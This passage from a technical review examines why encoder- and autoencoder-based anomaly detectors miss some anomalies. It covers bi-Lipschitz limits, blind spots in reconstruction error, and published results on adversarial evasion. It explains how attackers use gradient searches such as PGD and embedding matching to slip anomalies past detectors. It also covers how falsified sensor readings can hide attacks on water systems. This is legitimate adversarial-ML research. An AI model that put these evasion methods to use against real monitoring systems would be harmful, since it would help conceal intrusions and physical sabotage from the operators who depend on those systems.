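No encoder with D smaller than d can be bi-Lipschitz over all inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this from the fact that spaces of different dimension have different topology. It also follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. An encoder with a finite upper constant is continuous, so for any r > 0, some pair of points 2r apart around every input has the same embedding, which rules out a positive L₁. Since r can be arbitrarily small, the encoder cannot be bi-Lipschitz even on a small ball of inputs.

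An encoder can still be bi-Lipschitz on the normal data if that data varies in few enough independent ways, but then the limit τ/L₁ does not cover inputs that vary in other ways.

Smith and colleagues point to another departure from the theory. Designers usually let g stretch distances by a factor of 3 to 6 per layer because this works better in practice, but when L is above 1, the lower constant 1 − L is negative and gives no guarantee. (The paper's appendix gives the lower constant as 1/(1 + L), which is too high. With g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every distance, while that formula gives two thirds.) Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues' paper to support the claim that spectral normalization leads to a bi-Lipschitz encoder, although the paper proves that this is impossible for encoders that reduce the dimension.

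Smith and colleagues looked at how such networks shrink an image to explain why the networks still detect unfamiliar images well. A layer that halves the resolution is equivalent to a full-resolution layer followed by dropping every second pixel in each direction. This can make fine patterns indistinguishable. For example, the rows 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. Coarse patterns, such as the outline of an object, survive. The paper proves that a residual block with L below 1 approximately preserves the coarse part of the difference between two images if coarse patterns dominate that difference wherever the block applies ReLU.

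In a set of clothing pictures, 86% of the images met the condition, but only 18% to 54% of the networks' internal representations did. The predicted behaviour was more common than the condition for it. With L below 1, the tested images showed no violations. With a looser limit on L, or no limit, the behaviour still occurred in at least 85% of cases in every block, so the residual architecture may account for much of it. The theory does not guarantee that fine detail is preserved, including some of the detail that makes a thin scratch visible.

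### Searching for near-collisions

Ordinary test images rarely revealed collapse, so Smith and colleagues searched for it. A small step along one of the encoder's invisible directions leaves the embedding unchanged except for an error proportional to the square of the step length. Taking n steps of length ε in roughly the same overall direction moves the input a distance of about C = nε, while the errors add up to about

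$$n\varepsilon^2=C\varepsilon$$

Taking twice as many steps of half the length covers the same distance with half the error. The attacker can therefore make the embeddings as close as necessary without reducing the distance between the inputs. This argument requires a smooth encoder. With a ReLU network, the path has to bend at the borders between linear regions.

Finding all the invisible directions of a large network takes a lot of computation, so the practical version of the search starts with a random direction. It calculates the gradient of the distance between the current embedding and the original one, then removes the part of the random direction that lies along this gradient. A small step in the remaining direction changes the distance very little. Repeating this produced images that were far from the original but had embeddings similar to the original's, even when the search allowed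 only coarse changes. This result is consistent with both the tests on unaltered images and the theorem, because the search found inputs whose internal representations violate the theorem's condition.

Smith and colleagues then forced the network to meet the condition by adding a filter after each residual block to remove fine patterns. The search no longer found near-collisions that used only coarse changes, but it still found others, and the filters made the network much less accurate. Because the search starts from an ordinary image and moves away from it, it shows that near-collisions exist but not that an attacker could disguise a particular anomaly.

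### What the constraint adds in practice

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared encoders with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. They credit most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections. Using both improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue.

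The constraint also made the classifiers less accurate on altered versions of familiar data. A network trained on grey digits, for instance, did worse on coloured ones if its encoder had to preserve colour. The corresponding problem in an anomaly detector would be false alarms when something harmless changes, such as the lighting in a factory.

Postels and colleagues note that the condition uses one fixed distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Moving a striped part one pixel to the side can change almost every pixel in the photograph, while a crack changes only a few. An encoder that preserves pixel distances would therefore treat the movement as the greater anomaly. To ignore the movement, the encoder must shrink some large pixel distances, which lowers L₁.

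### Setting both constants directly

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, built an encoder whose constants a designer sets for the whole network instead of layer by layer. It starts from a learned function F that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The encoder is

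$$f(x)=\underset{y}{\mathrm{argmax}}\,\{y\cdot x-F(y)\}+\alpha x$$

In one dimension, the best y satisfies F′(y) = x. If F′ has a slope of at least 1/β everywhere, its inverse has a slope between 0 and β, and adding αx gives a slope between α and α + β. These bounds are L₁ and L₂, and the result also holds in higher dimensions.

The constants this method sets can be much closer to the network's real behaviour than limits imposed on each layer. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained several networks to imitate a function with a sudden jump, limiting each to a maximum stretching factor of 50. Their network reached 99.9% of that limit, and one with spectral normalization reached 32.5%. However, their method has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, and each iteration takes roughly ten times as much computation as in a conventional network. The basic version also requires D = d and can only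 represent functions that are gradients of convex functions.

To test detection, they put this encoder into an existing method that only penalises distortion during training. With clothing pictures as the familiar data, the AUROC rose from 86.2% to 89.6% on handwritten digits and from 90.0% to 96.4% on letters. But they set α to 0 in this test, which left the encoder with no guaranteed lower constant, so the improvement doesn't show that limiting how much an encoder shrinks distances helps detection.

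## Anomalies that autoencoders reconstruct well

Reconstruction error misses anomalies that appear only in what the encoder keeps. In the login example, the encoder keeps the number of connections, in hundreds, and drops failed logins, so the error catches the password guesser. But a flood of 50,000 connections in one minute with no failed logins is the input (500, 0), which the autoencoder reconstructs as (500, 0), so the error is zero.

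Ordinary training does not prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing anomalies well. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out that training minimises the reconstruction error on normal data but does not constrain it elsewhere. A detector needs an error that rises as inputs become less probable under normal behaviour.

### Exact copies at any distance

Bouman and Heskes prove that PCA fails in this way whatever data it learned from. Let V be the matrix whose D columns are the directions that PCA keeps. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. If the data has an average of zero, the encoder is f(x) = Vᵀx and the decoder is g(z) = Vz. Now take any list c of D numbers and let a = Vc, which is a combination of the kept directions. Its copy is

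$$g(f(a))=VV^{\top}Vc=Vc=a$$

so the reconstruction error is exactly zero. The proof puts no limit on the length of c. For every normal record x,

$$\lVert a-x\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert V^{\top}a-V^{\top}x\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert c\rVert-\lVert V^{\top}x\rVert$$

because the encoder never lengthens a distance. An attacker who makes c longer than the longest normal embedding by some amount δ therefore gets an input at least δ away from every normal record, with no error at all.

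An autoencoder can reconstruct an anomaly well when the anomaly obeys the same laws as normal data. *Dimensionality Reduction and Anomaly Detection for CPPS Data using Autoencoder* (Eiteneuer, Hranisavljevic and Niggemann, 2019) describes a water tank whose outflow is proportional to the square root of the water level. If an autoencoder learns this law and extrapolates it beyond the training data, it will accurately reconstruct a reading from an overfull tank, as long as the outflow matches the level.

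The change needed to disguise a given anomaly also depends on which score the detector uses. To match a normal record's embedding, the attacker has to remove u, the part of the difference between the two records that the encoder keeps. To match its reconstruction error, the attacker has to remove n, the part that the encoder drops, and can leave u intact. With 121 inputs and an encoder that keeps 8 randomly chosen directions, the length of u is about 26% of the distance between the records, and the length of n is about 97%. With 60 directions, each is about 70%. A larger D therefore makes evasion harder against an embedding score and easier against reconstruction error, and at D = d PCA reconstructs every input perfectly. PCA's directions are not random, however, so the flood at (500, 0) passes without any change even at D = 1.

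### Linear and ReLU autoencoders

A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum projects onto the same subspace as PCA. Its encoder may mix the D numbers with an invertible matrix C, giving f(x) = CVᵀx, but the decoder g(z) = VC⁻¹z reverses the mixing, so the reconstruction is still VVᵀx. Bouman and Heskes show that optimal biases only subtract the data's mean before encoding and add it back afterwards. Extra linear layers don't change the reconstruction either, because their matrices multiply into a single matrix.

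With ReLU, the failure can be one-sided. Suppose that normal inputs lie between (1, 1) and (3, 3) on the diagonal, and that the autoencoder is

$$f(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y),\qquad g(z)=\left(\tfrac z2,\tfrac z2\right)$$

It copies (1000, 1000) perfectly. At (−5, −5) the neuron is off, so the copy is (0, 0) and the squared error is 50.

Bouman and Heskes expect similar behaviour in larger ReLU networks, because beyond some edge of the data no more neurons switch on or off. A finite network has finitely many linear regions, so an input that moves far enough in a straight line enters a last region and stays there. In that region the copy is Ax + b for a fixed matrix A and vector b, and moving the input by v changes the difference between the input and its copy by v − Av. If Av = v, the error stays constant however far the input moves in that direction. A trained network rarely meets this condition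 exactly, but it may come close. If v has length 1 and v − Av has length 0.01, moving the input 100 units along v lengthens the difference by at most 1.

### Tests in two dimensions

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane to see where it was low. The autoencoders compressed each point to a single number. Each cluster of normal data had 100 points, and another dataset followed a noisy parabola.

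A ReLU network trained on one cluster reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched, but the errors were still low enough to be a problem. Training on the parabola produced even larger such regions, both for the small network and for one with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons. When trained on two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in the gap between them well.

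Sigmoid networks did better on the single cluster. A sigmoid flattens for large inputs, so the region of low error ended roughly where the data did. With two clusters, though, points in a strip between them had lower error than many, but not all, normal points. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, because the gradients shrink towards zero as they pass back through the layers.

### Images that are almost digits

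Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, using an embedding of only two numbers. They decoded a grid of points in the embedding into images, ran each image through the autoencoder again, and measured the error. At one point outside the area that the normal digits occupied, the image had some features of the three digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. (These are presumably sums over the pixels, since the average over values between 0 and 1 could not exceed 1.)

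A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, had a small region of very low error where the two classes met. An image from this region mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61.

Part of the gap arises because the decoder generated these images from two numbers, so they lack the details of real handwriting that it cannot reproduce. A low error on a decoded image is a failure only if the image is abnormal. In another low-error region of the second autoencoder, the image was a slanted 1, which is uncommon but normal.

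A detector could also flag unusually low errors, since no normal image came near 0.014. An attacker could get around this by adding a little noise to the image, which would raise its error into the normal range. A more serious limitation is that the search builds an anomaly from scratch, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could give a particular harmful input such a low error without removing the harm.

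Whether the failures occurred depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that an autoencoder can appear to work well and still miss future anomalies, and that normal data alone are not enough to determine whether it will. They recommend searching each trained autoencoder for anomalies that it reconstructs well. A grid search is enough for a two-dimensional embedding, but larger embeddings may need a gradient search such as PGD.

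### Normal data of several kinds

Linear autoencoders give the simplest example of how a gap between clusters can hide anomalies. Suppose some users open many connections and others transfer many files, but nobody does both. The normal data then lies on two lines, (x, 0) and (0, y). A linear autoencoder that copies both lines correctly must also copy every sum of points on them, so it copies the whole plane. An intruder at (5, 5), who does both, therefore has a reconstruction error of zero.

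*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "join blindness" and interprets the failures that Bouman and Heskes found as cases of it. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which an autoencoder with too little capacity keeps only what all kinds of normal data have in common. If one number has to represent both lines, some normal users will have large errors and set off false alarms. A nonlinear network can in principle reconstruct only the two lines, but reconstruction training alone does not push it to do so.

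Yamaç and colleagues increase the embedding of the autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s from 2 numbers to 9 so that it can keep what is specific to each digit. They note that the autoencoder may then also accurately copy a 1, which belongs to none of the three classes. To remedy this, they retrain the network on altered normal images so that its copies stay away from the alterations, but they prove a guarantee only for the neighbourhoods of alterations used in training.

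### Whether a smaller embedding prevents the failure

Designers commonly make the embedding narrow because a wide one might let the autoencoder learn the "identical shortcut", copying every input unchanged. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that this cannot happen if the embedding is less than half as wide as the layer before it. They consider the two linear maps into and out of the embedding. If the layer before the embedding has m numbers and the embedding has D, copying that layer exactly requires m² equations to hold. The two weight matrices contain only 2mD adjustable entries, which is fewer than m² when D is less than m/2.

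The conclusion is correct, but the condition is stricter than necessary. The product of the two matrices has rank at most D, so it cannot be the identity for any D below m. For any continuous network, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem rules out the full shortcut whenever D is below d, because two different inputs then have the same embedding and get the same reconstruction, which is wrong for at least one of them.

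An autoencoder that cannot copy every input perfectly can still reconstruct many anomalies well. PCA with D = 1 has this limit, yet it reproduces every point on an infinite line. Bouman and Heskes chose two-dimensional embeddings for their digits to rule out perfect copying of every input as the cause of the good reconstructions.

Cai and colleagues treat a diseased scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion, and argue that an ideal embedding would contain all the information in the healthy part and none about the lesion. They do not claim that avoiding the shortcut is enough. They therefore recommend limiting the information in the embedding to roughly the amount in normal data, which they do by making the embedding smaller. The table gives their AUROCs on two sets of chest X-rays and two of brain MRI scans.

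| Embedding size D | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% |

An embedding of 4 numbers was best for the X-rays but scored 16 points below the best size, 32, on the Brain Tumor scans. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to MRI scans containing more information. They used the test results to find the best size, which they acknowledge is a weakness, since a hospital with only healthy scans could not do the same.

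Other tests cast doubt on whether an autoencoder needs a narrow embedding. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, made the embedding at least as large as the input, added skip connections that carry information past the embedding, or did both. They tested ordinary and several probabilistic autoencoders on images, tables and sensor data. The average AUROC was 82.5% with a narrow embedding, 83.5% with a wide one, 86.6% with a narrow one plus skip connections, and 86.7% with both changes. Adding only skip connections gave nearly all of the gain from both changes.

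The averages combine very different results. With CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the best AUROC rose from 69.6% to 84.9% when skip connections bypassed the narrow embedding. With pictures of clothes as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, an ordinary autoencoder's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 85.8% with both changes. Yong and Brintrup suggest that oversized autoencoders may reproduce the nearest training example instead of the input, which would give anomalies a large error. They have not proved that such networks never learn to copy their input, and they did not test anomalies altered to evade the detector.

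### Scoring the embedding and the copy together

A distance between embeddings and a reconstruction error can each cover what the other misses. Suppose again that normal data lies along (1, 1), and let

$$f(x,y)=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad g(z)=\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt2},\frac{z}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

By the null-space argument, adding t(1, −1) to the normal input (1, 1) leaves the embedding at √2 for every t. The squared reconstruction error, however, is 2t². Large multiples of (1, 1) have zero reconstruction error, but their embeddings are far from the normal ones.

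| Input | Embedding distance from (1, 1) | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −2), where t = 3 | 0 | 18 |
| (10, 10) | 12.7 | 0 |

A detector that raises an alarm when either the embedding distance or the reconstruction error is large catches both anomalies. In this example, the squares of these two numbers add up to the squared distance between the two inputs, so at least one of them must be large for any input far from the normal data. Checking both therefore amounts to measuring distance in the original input, except that the designer can set a separate tolerance for each.

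A weaker limit holds for nonlinear autoencoders. Suppose that the detector accepts a because its squared reconstruction error is at most η and its embedding lies within τ of that of a stored normal input m, whose own squared error is also at most η. If the decoder stretches no distance by more than a factor K, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert a-m\rVert\ \le\ 2\sqrt\eta+K\tau$$

This limit works for any D, whereas the earlier limit for embedding distances alone, τ/L₁, requires an encoder that never shrinks distances too much, which is impossible over all inputs when D is below d. But the new limit may be too loose to help, since η has to be large enough for normal inputs to pass and K can be large. In the test with 4s, 5s and 7s, even the best-reconstructed normal image had an error of 8.47. If that is a sum over pixels, it is about the error from turning eight black pixels white, so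 a small defect could go undetected at any usable threshold.

### How combined scores performed

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, began from the same blind spot. An autoencoder they trained only on 0s copied some other digits better than it copied about half of the 0s in the test set. They therefore added a distance in the embedding to the score:

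$$s(x)=\alpha\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}+\beta\,\ell\big(x,g(z)\big),\qquad z=f(x)$$

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error, μ is the average normal embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the normal embeddings vary. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations from μ in directions where normal embeddings vary little. They set α and β so that both terms varied equally on a separate set of normal images, so they needed no anomalies to choose these values.

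They trained autoencoders on one digit at a time and used the other nine digits as anomalies. At the embedding size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. For 8s, AUROC rose from 77.8% to 83.6%. It fell slightly for 1s and dropped from 92.0% to 80.2% for 5s. The best embedding size for reconstruction error on 5s was only two numbers, which may have held too little information for a useful distance. With 32 numbers, the combined score on 5s reached 94.4%.

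Eiteneuer and colleagues also found that the two scores work best with embeddings of different sizes. They treated each digit in turn as the anomaly and trained on the other nine. Reconstruction error did best with an embedding of 7 numbers, at an average AUROC of 90%, and nearest-neighbour distance in the embedding did best with 20, at 93%. The same nearest-neighbour method reached 85% on the raw pixels. A designer who uses one autoencoder for both scores therefore has to compromise on the embedding size. On wind turbine data with 12 measured variables, a detector that raised an alarm if either score was too high worked best with an embedding of 9 numbers, although the data appeared to vary in only about 6 independent ways.

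Reconstruction error can also be useful within an embedding. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, trained networks on 26 tabular datasets with tasks such as recognising which rotation had been applied to a record. They then applied PCA to the normal embeddings, removed the main directions, and used the length of what remained as the anomaly score. This score is PCA's reconstruction error, computed on embeddings instead of inputs.

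It worked better than nearest-neighbour distance on the full embeddings. When Mai and colleagues ran several detectors on only the remaining directions, removing the top 10% of the main ones brought most of the improvement. A linear classifier given labelled anomalies could still separate them from normal data in most embeddings. Mai and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks had added irrelevant directions that obscured the difference between anomalies and normal data, rather than mixing the two together.

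The effect was large on an extract from KDDCUP99 with three numbers per record. After training on the rotation task, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 71.8%, while the remaining directions gave about 99%. Across all the datasets, however, nearest-neighbour distance on the raw records beat every score computed from the learned embeddings. An attacker could also evade a score based on the remaining directions, because changes to the embedding along the removed ones do not affect it.

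### Why distances in the embedding may not be enough

Bouman and Heskes doubt that adding a distance or density measured in the embedding makes a nonlinear autoencoder reliable, because adversarial anomalies can have embeddings close to normal ones. For example, the embedding of the image that mixed a 0 and a 1 lay where the two classes met, near normal embeddings, and the image had a lower reconstruction error than any normal image. A short step in a two-dimensional embedding can change the decoded image a lot, which makes K in the bound large.

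The choice of distance also matters here. Denouden and colleagues measured distance from a single average because each of their autoencoders learned only one digit, and they left the case of several normal classes to future work. With two classes, the average lies between them, so the Mahalanobis distance can be smallest where the mixed images are. Distance to the nearest stored embedding avoids this problem if there is a clear gap between the classes, but not if they touch. The anomaly from the autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s lay outside the normal embeddings, so a distance score might well have caught it. Bouman and Heskes did not report testing a combined detector on either image.

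## Searching for evading inputs, and how trained detectors have fared

Bouman and Heskes looked for any abnormal image that their autoencoders would reconstruct well. An attacker usually has less freedom, because they start with a particular anomaly a, such as a photograph of a cracked part, and need a change δ that gets it past the detector without removing the crack. No formula gives such a change for a typical trained encoder, so attackers search for one step by step.

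### The attack as an optimisation

The most direct search lowers the anomaly score itself:

$$\min_{\delta}\ s(a+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker typically runs PGD on this problem and can stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold.

Another version of the search picks a normal input x and tries to copy its embedding:

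$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(a+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Sabour, Cao and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this idea on image networks in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). The search starts from a source image and moves its internal representation at a chosen layer towards that of a guide image, while a limit on the change to each pixel keeps the picture close to the source (*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). They found that changes too small to notice were enough to make the representation resemble that of a different natural image. When they converted altered representations back into pictures, the pictures looked like the guide (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The method needs a guide image but no class label, so it carries over easily to detectors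 that learn from normal data alone.

An attacker who copies the embedding of x closely enough doesn't need to know how the detector scores embeddings, because any scoring method will give nearly the same score as for x.

Giving an anomaly a the embedding of a normal input x can backfire against a detector that uses reconstruction error. The decoder then rebuilds something close to x while the input still looks like a, so the error can be large. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, therefore attack autoencoders through the reconstruction error itself, using PGD to lower it for anomalies and raise it for normal inputs.

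The attacker can check a success by running the result through the detector, but a failed search doesn't prove that no evading input exists.

### Why a wide embedding does not stop the search

An exact collision has to satisfy D equations at once, one for each number in the embedding. Evasion only has to satisfy one inequality, a score below the threshold. The difference matters most when the embedding is wide. Take the encoder

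$$f(x,y)=(x+100y,\ 0.01x,\ y)$$

The embedding map has d = 2 and D = 3, and it is injective because the last two outputs determine x and y. Suppose that the only stored normal input is (0, 0), the score is the distance to its embedding, and the threshold is 0.1. The anomaly (5, 0) has the embedding (5, 0.05, 0) and a score of about 5, so the detector flags it. To match the normal embedding exactly, the attacker would have to change the input to (0, 0), which is no longer an anomaly. But lowering y by 0.05 gives the embedding (0, 0.05, −0.05) and a score of about 0.07, so the detector accepts (5, −0.05) even though x is still 5.

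This attack changes y because even a small change in y moves the embedding enough to cancel the effect of x. That is almost the opposite of a null-space attack, which makes changes that have no effect on the embedding. Even with the third output, the encoder's bi-Lipschitz constant L₂ is large, because it stretches some changes about a hundredfold, and L₁ is small, because it maps (5, −0.05) and (0, 0), which are 5 apart, to points only 0.07 apart.

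The earlier estimate for small changes to every input supports the same conclusion. The score can fall by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient, a formula that does not include D. A wider embedding may change the gradient, but it will not necessarily reduce that sum.

### Results for detectors without a defence

In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) attacked a range of existing detectors to compare them with COBRA, their own hardened detector. On CIFAR-10, they treated each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies, then averaged the results. For example, a detector trained only on cars might be tested on a photograph of a cat. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

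They ran PGD for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. They also used AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, which includes gradient-based methods and one that uses only the model's outputs. Part of AutoAttack requires a classifier with at least three outputs, so they replaced that part with PGD for detectors that output a single score.

| Detector | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
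|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | 8.7% | 16.6% |
| CSI | 94.3% | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| MSAD | 97.2% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Transformaly | 98.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| PatchCore | 68.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

All figures are AUROCs. PANDA scored 1.2% under AutoAttack. CSI learns by comparing altered versions of the normal images, while MSAD, Transformaly, PatchCore and PANDA start from networks already trained on large image collections. This pretraining helped most of them on unaltered images but gave no visible protection under attack.

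The paper labels the last column AutoAttack in the caption but Adaptive AutoAttack, a later variant, in the surrounding text. The caption is probably right, because *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) gives the same CIFAR-10 values for Deep SVDD, PatchCore and five other detectors and labels them AutoAttack results.

PatchCore's 68.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images understates its ability, since the method was designed to find defects in manufactured goods. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products and materials, it scored 99.1%. PGD reduced this to 7.2% with a budget of only 2/255. Two other detectors also fell sharply on the same photographs, ReContrast from 99.5% to 6.1% and DRÆM from 98.0% to 1.3%. Under attack, PatchCore scored 18.4% on carpets and 0.0% on screws.

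*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) used a larger budget of 8/255 for small images and kept 2/255 for large ones. Its comparison includes EXOE, a detector built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. EXOE's average AUROC over 11 datasets, which include medical scans and industrial parts, fell from 86.5% to 0.3% under PGD with 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10 alone it fell from 99.6% to 0.3%. Doubling the budget on CIFAR-10 from 4/255 to 8/255 also lowered Transformaly's AUROC from 3.7% to 0.0% and CSI's from 10.6% to 2.7%.

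These three papers come from overlapping groups of researchers, and each presents a defence that looks better when its competitors do worse. That is a reason to want replication, but not to dismiss the pattern. Lo and colleagues, at a different university, also found existing detectors vulnerable when they tested seven on five datasets.

### What an AUROC near zero means

Mirzaei's groups altered the normal test images as well as the anomalies in all three papers, so an AUROC of 1.2% does not mean that 98.8% of the anomalies evaded the detector.

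Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3, three anomalies score 5, 6 and 7, and the threshold is 3.5. An attacker with a given budget can shift any score by 2.7.

| What the attacker alters | Normal scores | Anomaly scores | AUROC | Anomalies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 100% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Anomalies only | 1, 2, 3 | 2.3, 3.3, 4.3 | 89% | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
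| Both | 3.7, 4.7, 5.7 | 2.3, 3.3, 4.3 | 11% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The detector misses the same two of the three anomalies in both of the last two rows, but the AUROC is 89% in one and 11% in the other. To measure the fraction missed, which AUROC doesn't, a tester has to fix the threshold on unaltered normal data, alter only the anomalies, and count how many the detector misses.

Altering both normal inputs and anomalies instead tests whether the detector's ranking survives when an attacker can change any input. Lo and colleagues argue for this test because it is stronger than earlier ones that altered only one of the two groups. *RODEO* reports that some detectors do worse there than in their designers' own publications because it alters both groups and uses the larger budget. The test assumes too much for an intruder on a network, who seldom controls what everyone else sends. It fits better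 where someone wants operators to lose trust in a detector and switch it off.

Other measures from the same test also combine the two effects. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues report how often normal images set off the alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. For Transformaly on CIFAR-10, this rate rose from 8.4% to 99.6% under attack. To catch that share of the disguised anomalies, an operator would therefore have to accept false alarms on nearly all of the altered normal images.

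Reversing the verdicts of a detector with an AUROC below 50% would not make it reliable. Reversal would raise an AUROC of 1% to 99% on the same altered images, but the detector would then be wrong about almost all unaltered ones, and an attacker who learned of the reversal would push the scores the other way.

### How much depends on the attack

Each attacked AUROC is only an upper limit on the detector's robustness under the same test, because a better search could lower it further. In the CIFAR-10 table, AutoAttack, which is regarded as a demanding test, lowered AUROC more than plain PGD did for four of the five detectors, but PGD lowered it more for Deep SVDD (to 8.7%, against 16.6% under AutoAttack). An attacker can try both and keep whichever works better, so the lower figure for each detector is the relevant one.

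Deep SVDD's results under attack vary a lot between papers. *Killing It with Zero-Shot* describes PGD with 100 steps from a single starting point and gives AUROCs of 31.7% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on pictures of clothes. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues give 8.7% and 7.9%, using ten times as many steps and starting points with the same perturbation budget. Both papers give identical AUROCs on unaltered images, so the weaker attack may have missed most of the evading inputs.

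That may be right, but it doesn't fit the other rows. The two papers give identical PGD results on CIFAR-10 for MSAD, Transformaly and PatchCore, though they describe different attacks. Perhaps the researchers reused some figures, or one of the descriptions is inaccurate. Either way, the published numbers for Deep SVDD are too inconsistent to support a claim that it resists attack better than the others.

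### What the failures say about dimension reduction

These results are weak evidence that encoders lose too much information. An anomaly that differs from normal data only in what the encoder discards gets a normal score before anyone alters it, so it already lowers the AUROC on unaltered images. When Transformaly's AUROC falls from 98.3% to 3.7%, the drop comes from anomalies that the encoder had separated from normal images quite well.

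The size of the budget also suggests that the attack on a version of COBRA trained without attacked images relied on small changes that the encoder amplifies, much like the changes in y in the three-output example. COBRA reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to an embedding of 128. If its encoder were a random linear projection, an attacker who wanted an image to match the embedding of a given normal image exactly would have to change it by about √(128/3072), or 20%, of the distance between the two images. If two photographs typically differ by 0.25 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 covers at most 6% of that distance, or 13% if the attacker alters both photographs. Yet Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues found that the attack cut this version's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 1.7%. The comparison is rough, because reversing a ranking takes a smaller change than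 matching an embedding exactly.

Two comparisons keep the network design the same and change only the training. Including attacked images in COBRA's training raised its AUROC under attack from 1.7% to 62.3% but lowered its AUROC on unaltered images from 94.3% to 83.7%. *Killing It with Zero-Shot* scores images by their distance to the nearest normal embeddings from a ResNet-18, a common image network. AutoAttack reduced its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 0.0% with ordinary pretrained weights, and from 89.7% to 60.6% with weights from a network trained to resist attacks. A detector can therefore compress its input heavily without failing completely at these attack budgets. Detectors can also fail this way without compression, since small changes distorted the scores of the flow GLOW, which has D = d.

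None of these comparisons varies D while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show whether a wider embedding would have helped slightly, made no difference or hurt. Lo and colleagues compress the embedding further as a defence, contrary to the advice in the MemStream paper. They reason that a detector needs to retain information only about normal data, so it can discard much of what an attacker might use.

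The tests also barely examine the null-space problem. A small embedding guarantees that some large changes to the input are invisible to the detector, such as the password guesser's 50 failed logins, but the tests exclude them by limiting changes to 4/255 per colour value. A detector could pass all of these tests and still accept inputs that are far from all normal data.

### Attackers who can change only some of the readings

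Image benchmarks let the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. Attackers outside the laboratory can often change a few inputs by a large amount but cannot touch the rest. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies this case in water distribution. Local controllers send sensor readings to a central monitoring system, which feeds them to a detector based on reconstruction error. The attacker is already interfering with the physical process and wants to hide this by falsifying some of the readings before they reach the central system.

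Here, disguising the attack doesn't weaken it. An overflowing tank keeps overflowing whatever reading the monitoring system receives. The password guesser and the owner of the cracked part have to preserve whatever makes their input harmful, but this attacker can change a reading as much as necessary. The attacker's limits are access to the sensors and the need to keep the readings consistent with one another.

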